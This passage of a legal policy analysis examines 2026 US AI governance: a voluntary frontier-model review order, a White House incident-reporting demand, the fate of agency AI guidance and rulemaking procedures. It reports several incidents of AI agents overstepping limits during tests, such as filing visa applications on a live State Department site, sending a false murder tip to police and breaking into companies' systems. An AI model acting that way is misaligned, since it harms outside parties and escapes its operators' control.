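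President Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, and that the signed order asks for up to 30. Most of the rest of the plan stayed the same. The draft already included the clause that rules out mandatory licensing, so the clause was not added in the revision as a concession to Sacks.

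The President gave several agencies 60 days to design a secret test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government early access, and then release the model first to "trusted partners" chosen with officials' help.

Participation is voluntary, so the President did not need a new law, and companies that stay out break no rule. Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not specify what other consequences they might face. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that these companies could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. A company that loses a contract this way could sue over that decision, but it could not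 use the APA to challenge the order itself, because the Supreme Court has held that the President is not an agency.

Commerce wrote to Anthropic ten days into the 60-day period. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". According to Steptoe, the list of organisations is not public and nobody can apply to join it. On 29 July, three days before the deadline, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that the agencies were close to finishing, but still saw open questions about how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary.

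Frazier and Rozenshtein object less to the content of the order than to the fact that a phone call could stop it. They consider the order about as mild as a serious federal response could be. They argued on 26 May that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a threat arrived and would probably overreach. Commerce sent its letter 17 days later. The President had signed the order by then, so the lack of an order cannot explain the letter, but the agencies had no framework ready to use instead.

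The objection that voluntary review might turn into licensing was reasonable, and Arnold & Porter also expects voluntary standards to become benchmarks for later rules. If an agency had proposed the framework for comment, others could have replied to that objection, which they can't do with a phone call, and the agency would have had to answer it in public. The agency would also have had to answer the opposite objection, since Steve Bannon and more than 60 of the President's supporters had urged mandatory testing a few days earlier.

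There is still a good case for voluntary cooperation, because officials can test a model before release without waiting years for a rule, and developers can fix the flaws officials find. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had testing agreements with leading developers. During the dispute in June, it tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found them extremely strong. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that review delays releases, lets officials favour some companies and may overload CAISI, but they think the security benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

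Cooperation also depends on companies expecting something in return. Anthropic worked with the government for weeks before Fable 5's launch to test its safeguards, but Commerce shut the model down three days after the launch. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable" instrument the government had. If officials can always use it, a developer may cooperate out of fear but cannot know that cooperating will protect its product.

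### The statement on reporting incidents

By September, AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers during tests. The President responded by creating an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He and the heads of leading developers also signed an accord endorsing outside audits and safety precautions. The accord is not legally binding, though the President called it "morally binding".

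On 9 October Anthropic told the task force about several incidents. In one, a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's public website instead of filling in a practice form. The department did not process any of them. The same day, the task force's leaders announced that developers "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear.

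The leaders cited no statute. They mentioned the task force and the accord, but the President cannot create a duty for private companies just by setting up a task force, and the accord is not binding even on its signatories. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states use roughly the same narrow definition, and none of the publicly known breakouts has clearly met it.

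The government could still try to punish developers indirectly for not reporting incidents. The FTC's chair helps lead the task force, and the agency can sue companies for deceiving consumers. A developer that had publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one might be sued, though the FTC would have to prove that consumers were misled. Agencies could also write reporting duties into their contracts. The federal computer crime statute is less useful, because prosecutors must prove that someone intended the unauthorised access, and nobody at Anthropic had told the model to file the applications.

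The statement uses words like "must" and "not optional", so it reads like a binding rule. If an agency had issued it as guidance and enforced it, a court would probably have struck it down as a legislative rule made without notice and comment. But Congress has not given the task force power to make or enforce rules, so a developer that ignored the statement would have nothing to challenge until an agency took action against it. Most large developers are unlikely to ignore the statement, because they saw in June how quickly Commerce could shut down a product.

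AI developers also had little help in deciding what to report. At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a reporting system. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

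The agencies' definition is much more useful than anything in the statement. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Such an incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an outsider's manipulation was the main cause. The agencies also defined near misses and asked developers to preserve evidence, investigate causes and write up what they learned. But a jailbreak discovered by a developer still falls within Michael's planned system and outside the agencies' definition, and the task force's demand to report "incidents" might or might not cover it.

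The meaning of "immediately" is just as uncertain. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The notice was months late if "immediately" runs from the event. If it runs from the discovery, the notice was perhaps two weeks late, or on time if a company may first check what happened.

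Candid reports also create legal risk, since they may give regulators and plaintiffs a record of what went wrong and when the company knew. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), citing an unnamed official, reports that on 12 November the task force's officials tried to reduce that risk by urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents. The limits would last for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. A memo dated 7 December made this more formal. According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), agencies are to propose ways of easing liability and to spend a year encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats voluntarily, including incidents they have no legal duty to disclose. Companies must still fix the weaknesses they report.

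In two months the administration went from calling reports "not optional" to offering companies a reward for volunteering them. The later position reflects the law more accurately and gives companies a better reason to report, but the protection it offers is weak. The memo asks agencies for proposals, so a company that reports now does not know what it will get. Agencies cannot stop customers or state governments from suing. A year of protection is also short, since the federal government usually has five years to seek a penalty. Congress gave companies firmer protection in a 2015 statute on sharing cyber threat information, but that protection has lapsed.

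On 3 December the Justice Department also issued informal guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Officials highlighted limits on what AI agents may do, live monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance concerns compliance with existing law, so it does not create the missing duty to report.

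### How far national security justifies these methods

| | Letter to Anthropic | Order on model review | Statement on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Took effect the day it arrived | Signed 12 days after the cancelled ceremony, but the framework was unfinished eight weeks later | Issued within hours, but without a reporting system |
| Clarity | Clear about who needed a licence, not about how to end the restriction | Clear that companies may refuse, but the test is secret | Unclear about what to report and how soon |
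| Reasons given | Two legal citations and no specific danger | Cybersecurity risks, in general terms | National security, without a statute |
| Who was heard | The company that reported the bypass, and Anthropic informally | Invited developers and the President's advisers | Anthropic, about its own incidents |
| Legal challenge | Narrow claims by Anthropic or an injured customer | Only if an agency penalises a company for staying out | Only once an agency acts on it |

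The government's best argument for the letter is that it had to act quickly and quietly, before anyone could exploit the bypass. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not publish. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for fearing that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models. Christakis acknowledges in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, or a disproportionate response to one. A divided D.C. Circuit panel took such concerns seriously in September, when it accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

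This argument justifies a fast and secret letter, but not one this broad. Secrecy was a reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from Anthropic, whose engineers had to fix the problem. The restriction also covered close allies, so Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them. Commerce exempted trusted users two weeks later, so it could probably have written a narrower letter at the start. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard way to assess such risks and the lack of remedies short of a shutdown. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process with clear rules, and members of Congress have proposed such powers.

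The task force was also responding to a real problem in October. OpenAI had waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached a government health statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that existing rules do not reliably bring such incidents to light. A government whose own systems are affected has good reason to demand prompt notice, even before it has a rule requiring it.

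A statute alone would not settle what companies must report. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", and lawyers still dispute whether that covers an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but only in non-binding guidelines. In October, the task force could have avoided much of this confusion by waiting a week for the agencies' definition or by announcing that it would adopt it. It had no need to keep the definition secret, since the agencies published it.

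## How long agency guidance on AI has lasted

Before 2025, most federal AI guidance explained how existing laws apply to the technology. The EEOC told employers how discrimination law covers hiring software, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders about their duties to customers turned down by an algorithm. An agency can usually withdraw such guidance as easily as it issued it, and several did after the presidency changed hands in January 2025.

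The table covers the best-known documents since 2022 and leaves out many minor ones.

| Document | Issued | Instrument | Comment before issue | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC on hiring tools and disability | May 2022 | Technical assistance | No | Removed January 2025 |
| EEOC on hiring tools and race or sex | May 2023 | Technical assistance | No | Removed January 2025 |
| CFPB on explaining credit denials | May 2022, September 2023 | Two circulars | No | Withdrawn May 2025 |
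| CFPB on algorithmic scores for workers | October 2024 | Circular | No | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| Labor Department on AI, pay and hiring | From April 2024 | Bulletin and web guides | No | Removed or marked as possibly outdated in 2025 |
| Budget office on government AI (M-24-10) | March 2024 | Memorandum to agencies | Yes | Replaced April 2025 |
| Its replacement (M-25-21) | April 2025 | Memorandum to agencies | No | In use in March 2026 |
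| FDA on clinical decision support | September 2022 | Guidance | Yes | Loosened January 2026 |
| FDA on planned model updates | December 2024 | Guidance | Yes | Reissued August 2025 |
| FDA on drug evidence and on AI devices | January 2025 | Two drafts | Invited on the drafts | Comments closed April 2025 |
| FTC on AI accuracy | July 2026 | Proposed policy statement | Yes | No final version by early December 2026 |

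The EEOC and CFPB documents lasted between six months and three years.

### How the documents disappeared

Many employers use software to rank applications or score recorded interviews. In its 2023 document, the EEOC explained how to check such a tool for discrimination under Title VII. If a tool passes 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.5. Since 1978, federal agencies have treated a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a rough warning sign. The EEOC added that an employer could be liable even if an outside company had designed the tool.

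*AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025) reports that the EEOC took its AI documents off its website on 27 January 2025, a week after the inauguration. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) links the removal to a presidential order of 23 January, which told agencies to review what they had done under President Biden's AI order and suspend anything inconsistent with the new policy. But the EEOC had published both documents before Biden signed his order in October 2023, so the agency went further than the new order strictly required. It did not ask for comments or publish a notice. According to the National Law Review, only a landing page with broken links and a video remained.

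The EEOC's acting chair could do this alone because the commissioners had never voted on the AI documents. They had voted on the agency's 2024 guidance on workplace harassment, and the acting chair said at the time that she could not rescind it without another vote. The EEOC then lacked enough members to vote until October 2025. It revoked the harassment guidance in January 2026, after a federal court in Texas had already vacated part of it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *EEOC Votes to Revoke 2024 Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace*. Because of the voting requirement, the harassment guidance lasted about a year longer than the AI documents.

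The Labor Department's AI guidance had included a bulletin on wage law and a guide for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* reports that the two agencies withdrew their AI guidance or labelled it as potentially "out of date". Such a label is arguably worse for an employer than removal, because it doesn't show which parts of the guidance the agency still supports.

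The CFPB acted more formally and on a larger scale, withdrawing 67 documents on 12 May 2025. The agency's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, includes its three circulars on algorithms. In the first, from 2022, the CFPB told lenders that they must give rejected applicants the specific reasons even if they use a complicated or opaque model. In the second, which the CFPB (2024) put on its website in September 2023 and in the Federal Register seven months later, it said that lenders could not pick a reason from the agency's sample form unless it was the real one. In the third, it warned employers that they need a worker's permission before buying certain background reports and algorithmic scores.

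The CFPB gave three arguments for the withdrawal in the Federal Register (2025). It now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement, so it had less need to explain the law. Finally, it did not think reliance on the documents was a reason to keep them, partly because companies know that guidance generally does not bind them. The last argument could justify withdrawing any guidance at any time, even if the guidance had persuaded a lender to spend money rebuilding its credit model to produce specific reasons.

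The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it would keep reviewing whether to restore any of the documents. It criticised a 2023 opinion on bank fees for going beyond the statute, but did not explain what was wrong with the circulars on algorithms. It even withdrew both a 2020 opinion on wage advances and the January 2025 notice that had rescinded that opinion. However, it left some guidance in place, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025).

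These removals led to little litigation because the finality and injury requirements are hard to meet in such cases. Losing advice about how to comply does not put an employer under a new duty. A job applicant can still sue the employer, so it is hard to show that the missing web page caused an injury. The CFPB had also given reasons for its withdrawal, which made it harder to challenge as arbitrary.

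### What remained in force

Lenders must still give reasons for a credit denial because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires it. Title VII still covers hiring software. In The Regulatory Review's *What Does the CFPB's Mass Guidance Withdrawal Mean?* (2025), former CFPB officials argued that the CFPB's withdrawal of its guidance would have little legal effect. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reached the same conclusion and told consumer lawyers that they could still cite the old documents for their reasoning. They can, but judges give less weight to a reading that the agency itself has abandoned. The CFPB's argument about credit denials can still persuade a judge because it stays close to the words of the statute.

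One Labor Department guide lost much of its legal basis on the second day of President Trump's second term, when he revoked a 1965 executive order against discrimination by federal contractors. Contractors still have duties under statutes that protect disabled people and veterans.

Enforcement has also changed, even where the law has not. The CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require. In September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice is unlawful if it harms one group more than others without good reason. Hiring software is most likely to break the law in this way, because its designers rarely set out to discriminate. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC also cut many of the statisticians and economists it would need to prove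 such cases.

Private plaintiffs and states have taken on more of the work of upholding antidiscrimination law. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its tools. A federal judge in California let the case proceed in 2024, and in 2025 let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued their own guidance affirming that civil rights protections in lending and employment are still enforceable, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

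The CFPB had to do more to change a binding rule. Its Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allowed disparate impact claims against lenders. In November 2025 the agency proposed to end these claims, and it took comments until 15 December. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) reports that it received more than 64,000. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the final rule, published on 22 April 2026, was largely the same as the proposal.

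Notice and comment therefore changed little in the text, but it gave lenders and civil rights groups eight months' warning before the rule took effect on 21 July, and gave opponents something definite to challenge. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

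### The budget office's memoranda

OMB, the White House budget office, issues memoranda to other agencies on their own use of AI. The memoranda bind officials but give the public no right to sue, so they are more like an employer's instructions to staff than guidance to an industry.

OMB published a draft of M-24-10 in November 2023, took comments for about a month and issued the final version in March 2024. Agencies had to identify AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety, such as software that helps decide who receives benefits, and apply minimum safeguards to them by 1 December 2024. In January 2025, President Trump told OMB to revise the memorandum. In April, a year after issuing M-24-10, OMB replaced it with M-25-21 without publishing a draft for comment.

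OMB kept much of the Biden-era guidance in its new version. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two. Agencies must still assess the effects of a high-risk system, test it before use, get an independent review and train the people who run it. They no longer have to tell the public in plain language about each system or let people opt out of it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work, and small pilot projects are exempt from the full requirements. Biden's version required agencies to look for and reduce discrimination in advance, while the new one mainly offers people an appeal afterwards.

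Guidance on agencies' use of AI has continued because a statute requires it. The AI in Government Act of 2020 directed OMB to issue a memorandum on the subject and update it every two years for a decade, so OMB could rewrite M-24-10 but could not withdraw it without a replacement. By contrast, no statute required the EEOC to advise employers on hiring software.

Replacing the memorandum still interrupted the safeguards, because OMB gave agencies another year to apply the new version. The first set was compulsory for about four months, and the second was not fully due until April 2026. Agencies may not have followed either set closely. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies and found that nearly half of agencies had not published the required public lists of their AI systems.

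### Why the FDA's guidance survived

The FDA has kept its main AI guidance through the same change of government. It also follows a stricter procedure for issuing guidance than most agencies do. Congress required this in 1997, and in 2000 the FDA set out the details in its good guidance practices regulation (21 CFR 10.115).

The regulation sorts guidance into two levels. Level 1 covers new interpretations of the law, significant changes of policy, and complex or highly controversial subjects. For these, the FDA announces a draft in the Federal Register, considers comments and then publishes a final version. It can skip the draft if taking comments first is not feasible or appropriate, but must then invite them afterwards. Level 2 covers existing practice and minor changes, which the FDA can post at once. At both levels, the FDA must avoid words such as "must" unless it is describing a legal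 requirement, and has to accept other methods that satisfy the law. Its staff may depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. Unlike notice and comment, the procedure does not require the FDA to answer every significant comment in public.

The FDA used this procedure for its guidance on planned model updates. A company normally needs new authorisation to make a significant change to a medical device, a rule that works less well for software retrained every few months than for a pacemaker. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024, asking companies to describe each planned change, the tests it must pass and its risks. A company that keeps to the plan can update its model without applying again.

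The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support concerns software that advises doctors. Congress decided in 2016 that some of this software is not a medical device, provided among other things that doctors can check the basis for its advice themselves. The FDA published a draft in 2019 and a final version in September 2022. The final version was much stricter than many companies had expected from the draft, and in 2023 an industry coalition petitioned the FDA to rescind it. In January 2026, without first publishing a draft, the FDA loosened the guidance. For example, it would no longer insist on regulating otherwise exempt software just because the software recommends a single treatment instead of several.

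The newest of the three concerns AI that companies use to produce evidence about drugs, for instance to predict which patients will suffer side effects. PolicyRisk's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) summarises the draft. The FDA took comments on it until 7 April 2025. A company would have to define what it uses the model for and show that the model can be trusted for that purpose, with more evidence where an error would do more harm. The draft does not cover AI that only helps to discover drugs or draft paperwork. The FDA published a companion draft on AI-enabled devices on the same day as this one.

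Procedure alone does not explain why this guidance lasted. OMB took comments on M-24-10, and the EEOC received tens of thousands on its harassment guidance, but neither document is still in effect. The CFPB said it would withdraw guidance even if the public had been able to comment on it. The FDA's good guidance practices regulation does not require the agency to take comments before withdrawing a document.

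The need for product approval is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. Companies cannot sell their products without the FDA's consent, whereas an employer can buy hiring software without asking the EEOC. Companies therefore follow FDA guidance closely and want the guidance to exist. If the FDA deleted its advice on planned updates, manufacturers would still have to submit applications, and reviewers would have to answer the same questions one company at a time.

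Another FDA document helps separate these explanations from politics. In June 2024 the agency published draft guidance on how companies should plan to enrol more patients from under-represented groups in clinical trials. Congress had required the plans, the FDA was following its usual procedure and the guidance affected applications for approval. But the agency removed it from its website in January 2025, after President Trump ordered agencies to end diversity programmes and remove material on "gender ideology". A group of doctors sued over the removal of this and many other health pages. In February Judge John Bates ordered the government to restore them, and in July he held that officials had acted unlawfully by removing them without proper reasons.

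That is only one case, but it suggests that the FDA's AI guidance survived mainly because the new administration did not object to it. Guidance that lets companies update models without a new application, or sell more software without applying at all, fits a policy of promoting AI. The two drafts from January 2025 are a harder test because they call for more evidence from companies. The doctors' lawsuit also suggests that deleting its pages without giving reasons left the EEOC more open to legal challenge than its critics realised, although a plaintiff would still have had to show an injury.

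### The FTC's policy statement

The FTC had mostly explained its views on AI in blog posts. It took several of these down in 2025, including a 2024 post on open-weight models. In December 2024 it had issued a binding order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. A year later it set that order aside too, with Rytr's consent, after concluding that the order burdened AI innovation and conflicted with the administration's policy (JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*).

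In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump then gave the FTC 90 days to issue a new statement explaining when federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws that make developers alter "truthful outputs". The statement was due on 11 March 2026, but the FTC published it on 1 July, and only as a proposal (Moriarty, 2026, in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The commissioners approved the proposal 2-0 and took comments until 31 July (FTC, 2026).

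The FTC reasons that consumers expect an AI system to pursue the goals they give it. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue an ideological goal instead may therefore be deceiving them. Ordinary mistakes, known as hallucinations, do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by telling users about its model's aims, but a line buried in the terms of service is not enough. The FTC's main example of a troubling state law is Colorado's AI act, which it fears could push developers to adjust a model's answers to avoid liability for discrimination. It adds that obeying a state law is no defence to deceiving consumers.

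This gives the President less than he asked for. The FTC concludes only that a state law is preempted "to the extent it conflicts" with federal law, which courts already accept, and its own reasoning makes a conflict hard to find. If a developer can tell users that it has adjusted a hiring model to comply with Colorado law, it can comply with both state and federal law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) outlines a possible reply, that such adjustments may be hard to disclose fully, so state law stands in the way of federal policy. But judges would decide this for themselves. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the FDA's claim that its drug-labelling rules overrode state law, in part because the agency had not let states comment on it. The FTC has let states comment on its proposed statement.

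Campaign groups objected to the preemption argument and raised other concerns. The privacy group EPIC (2026) called it false to suggest that a company could break federal law by complying with state AI laws. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Arnold & Porter expects companies to raise free speech objections too, and to argue that terms such as "accuracy" and "ideological objectives" are too vague for a system that can answer the same question in different ways.

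Even a final statement would be easy to reverse, because the commissioners or their successors could withdraw it by another vote. Companies would then have changed their models or disclosures to follow a reading of the law that no court had confirmed, while the state laws stayed in force.

### A comparison with the European Union

The European Commission also issues non-binding documents, but they interpret a law written for AI. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on which companies these duties cover, alongside a question-and-answer page that it can edit at any time.

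When the Commission consulted the public on the guidelines, it suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^22 computational operations to train it. It raised the figure to 10^23 in the final text. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Neither number is in the Act. An American court might object to them as one did to the eight-foot fence rule in *Hoctor*, but the Commission describes them only as indications, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

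The guidelines remain the Commission's published reading of the Act. They matter more now than when it issued them because, under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. A future Commission could rewrite the guidelines quickly, but it would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to remove the Act's duties.

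## Procedures that act fast and last longer

An agency that needs to act quickly has options between issuing a rule overnight and spending four years on one. It can put an expiry date on an interim rule, shorten the comment period, or publish guidance in a form that people can check and rely on. Congress can also authorize a faster procedure by statute, which removes much of the legal risk.

### Interim rules that expire

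Agencies often invite comments on an interim rule and then never answer them. In 1995 ACUS recommended that an agency that skips advance comments because of urgency should invite comments when it issues the rule, publish a reply to the significant ones and amend the rule where those comments justify a change. ACUS also encouraged judges not to strike down a rule that had been through this process just because the agency had lacked good cause at the start. The Supreme Court took a similar position in 2020 in *Little Sisters*. In 2024 ACUS urged agencies to involve the public even when they have good cause to skip advance comments.

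Agencies are free to ignore ACUS recommendations, and many have. The 26 major rules that GAO found had unanswered comments all date from 2003 or later, well after the 1995 recommendation.

Congress wrote this idea into Medicare law in 2003. HHS normally has three years to finalize an interim Medicare rule, and the rule lapses if HHS misses the deadline. HHS can keep the rule in effect by publishing a notice that explains the delay, and it can repeat the notice each year.

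Workplace safety law sets a stricter deadline. OSHA can issue an emergency standard that binds employers at once, but the statute directs it to issue a permanent one within six months. In June 2021 OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect health care workers from COVID-19. That December it withdrew everything except the record-keeping duties because it could not finish the permanent version in time. Nurses' unions sued, but in 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to order OSHA to finish the permanent standard, which the agency abandoned in January 2025.

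A six-month limit was too short, since agencies in GAO's sample of 16 rules took an average of 1.6 years to get from a proposal to a final rule. An expiry date of a year or 18 months would be more realistic for an AI rule. The expiry date would also force the agency to review anything that goes out of date quickly, such as a compute threshold. However, companies may spend money complying with a duty that later expires, though they can at least plan around a fixed date.

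### Shorter routes to an ordinary rule

ACUS recommended in 2011 that agencies generally allow at least 60 days for comments on significant rules and 30 for others. Courts have accepted shorter periods when an agency had a reason to hurry. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit upheld a 15-day period for a Nuclear Regulatory Commission fee rule that had a deadline from Congress. In 2012 the Fourth Circuit rejected a 10-day period for a farm labour rule, partly because the Labor Department had also refused to consider comments on the substance.

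Cutting a comment period from 60 days to 15 saves only six and a half weeks in a process that averages nearly 20 months. The shorter period most hurts groups without a lawyer already watching the Federal Register, such as small research teams. An agency would save more time by deciding in advance who will read the comments and who will approve the final text.

Direct final rules avoid the second round of drafting. Under the 1995 ACUS recommendation, the agency withdraws such a rule if anyone files a significant adverse comment, one that explains why the rule would be inappropriate or would not work without a change. The method is therefore unsuitable for contested safety standards but convenient for small corrections, such as updating the form on which developers report incidents.

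### Guidance that people can check and rely on

An agency can also publish draft guidance and take comments on it, as the FDA does for important subjects. ACUS did not recommend this for every document, because comments take staff time and an agency may respond by publishing less guidance. Drafts can also remain unfinished for years, as when the FDA took three years to finish its guidance on clinical decision support. Parrillo found that companies often follow the FDA's drafts even though they are not final.

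Two ACUS recommendations address the content of guidance. The first, from 2017, drew on Parrillo's interviews and covers policy statements. It advises agencies to state prominently that a policy statement does not bind the public, to give people a fair chance to argue for another lawful approach, and to train staff to listen. The second, from 2019, covers interpretive rules. It accepts that an agency may require its staff to apply one reading of the law, since a statute should not mean different things in different field offices, but it advises agencies to let people ask them to change, withdraw or waive that reading.

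These steps require few resources, but they depend on the officials who carry them out. The court gave no weight to the disclaimer on HHS's web-tracking bulletin. A disclaimer is more convincing if the agency can point to companies that proposed a different approach and succeeded.

Officials can also rewrite FAQs without leaving a trace. In 2021 ACUS recommended that agencies keep withdrawn guidance online, labelled as no longer in effect, with the date and an explanation. In January 2025 the EEOC instead left employers with broken links. A good FAQ would date each answer, keep the old wording and give a short reason for each change. The SBA dated its answers on pandemic loans, so borrowers could later prove what it had told them when they applied. An agency can still change its mind, but written reasons make the change easier to defend in court, and a public record may make officials more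 careful.

A safe harbour goes further by protecting people who followed the old answer. The Truth in Lending Act shields a lender that follows an official interpretation in good faith, even if the agency later withdraws it or a court rejects it. An agency cannot create that protection alone, but it can promise not to seek penalties for conduct that its earlier advice allowed. A statutory shield may leave people harmed by the conduct without a remedy, so Congress should limit it to formal answers and exclude casual staff emails. A safe harbour would suit AI companies that relied on BIS's advice about cloud computing when they signed data-centre contracts.

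### How Congress can authorise an interim rule

Good cause depends on a judge's view of the emergency. Congress can remove that uncertainty by exempting a rule from notice and comment, but the APA provides that a later statute changes its procedures only if it does so expressly.

In 1996 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to charge airlines that cross American airspace without landing. It directed the agency to publish the first fee schedule as an interim final rule, take comments on it and then issue a final rule. Foreign airlines sued, partly because the FAA had not taken comments first. In *Asiana Airlines v. FAA* (1998), the D.C. Circuit held that the FAA did not need good cause to skip advance comments, because Congress had laid out a procedure so different from the APA's that it must have meant to replace the usual one.

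The FAA lost the case anyway, because permission to skip public comment does not protect an agency from other legal challenges. The statute required fees to be directly related to the FAA's costs, but the agency had based them partly on how much the service was worth to each kind of flight, so the court vacated the fee schedule.

Whether a statute exempts an agency from notice and comment depends on its wording. Health insurance statutes let three departments issue "any interim final rules" that they consider appropriate. The departments relied on this for the 2017 contraception rules that later reached the Supreme Court in *Little Sisters*. In *California v. Azar* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the statutes allowed interim rules without exempting them from notice and comment, so the departments still needed good cause. The pandemic loan statute was safer because it let the SBA act without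 regard to the APA's notice requirements.

A well-drafted AI statute would therefore specify which parts of section 553 do not apply and set dates for comments and a final rule. It should probably also limit the exemption to the agency's first rule on each subject. BIS has a permanent exemption, which it used both to impose the AI Diffusion Rule and to drop it. With a one-time exemption, the agency could start quickly but would have to take comments before changing course.

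### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill had five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and add duties for developers with larger revenues and AI budgets.

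A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to finish three sets of rules. One would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which explain how developers manage catastrophic risks. Another would govern the licensing of independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess the largest developers. The last would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. Every rule would have to follow section 553. Trahan's office calls this "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority" in its *Section-by-Section Summary*.

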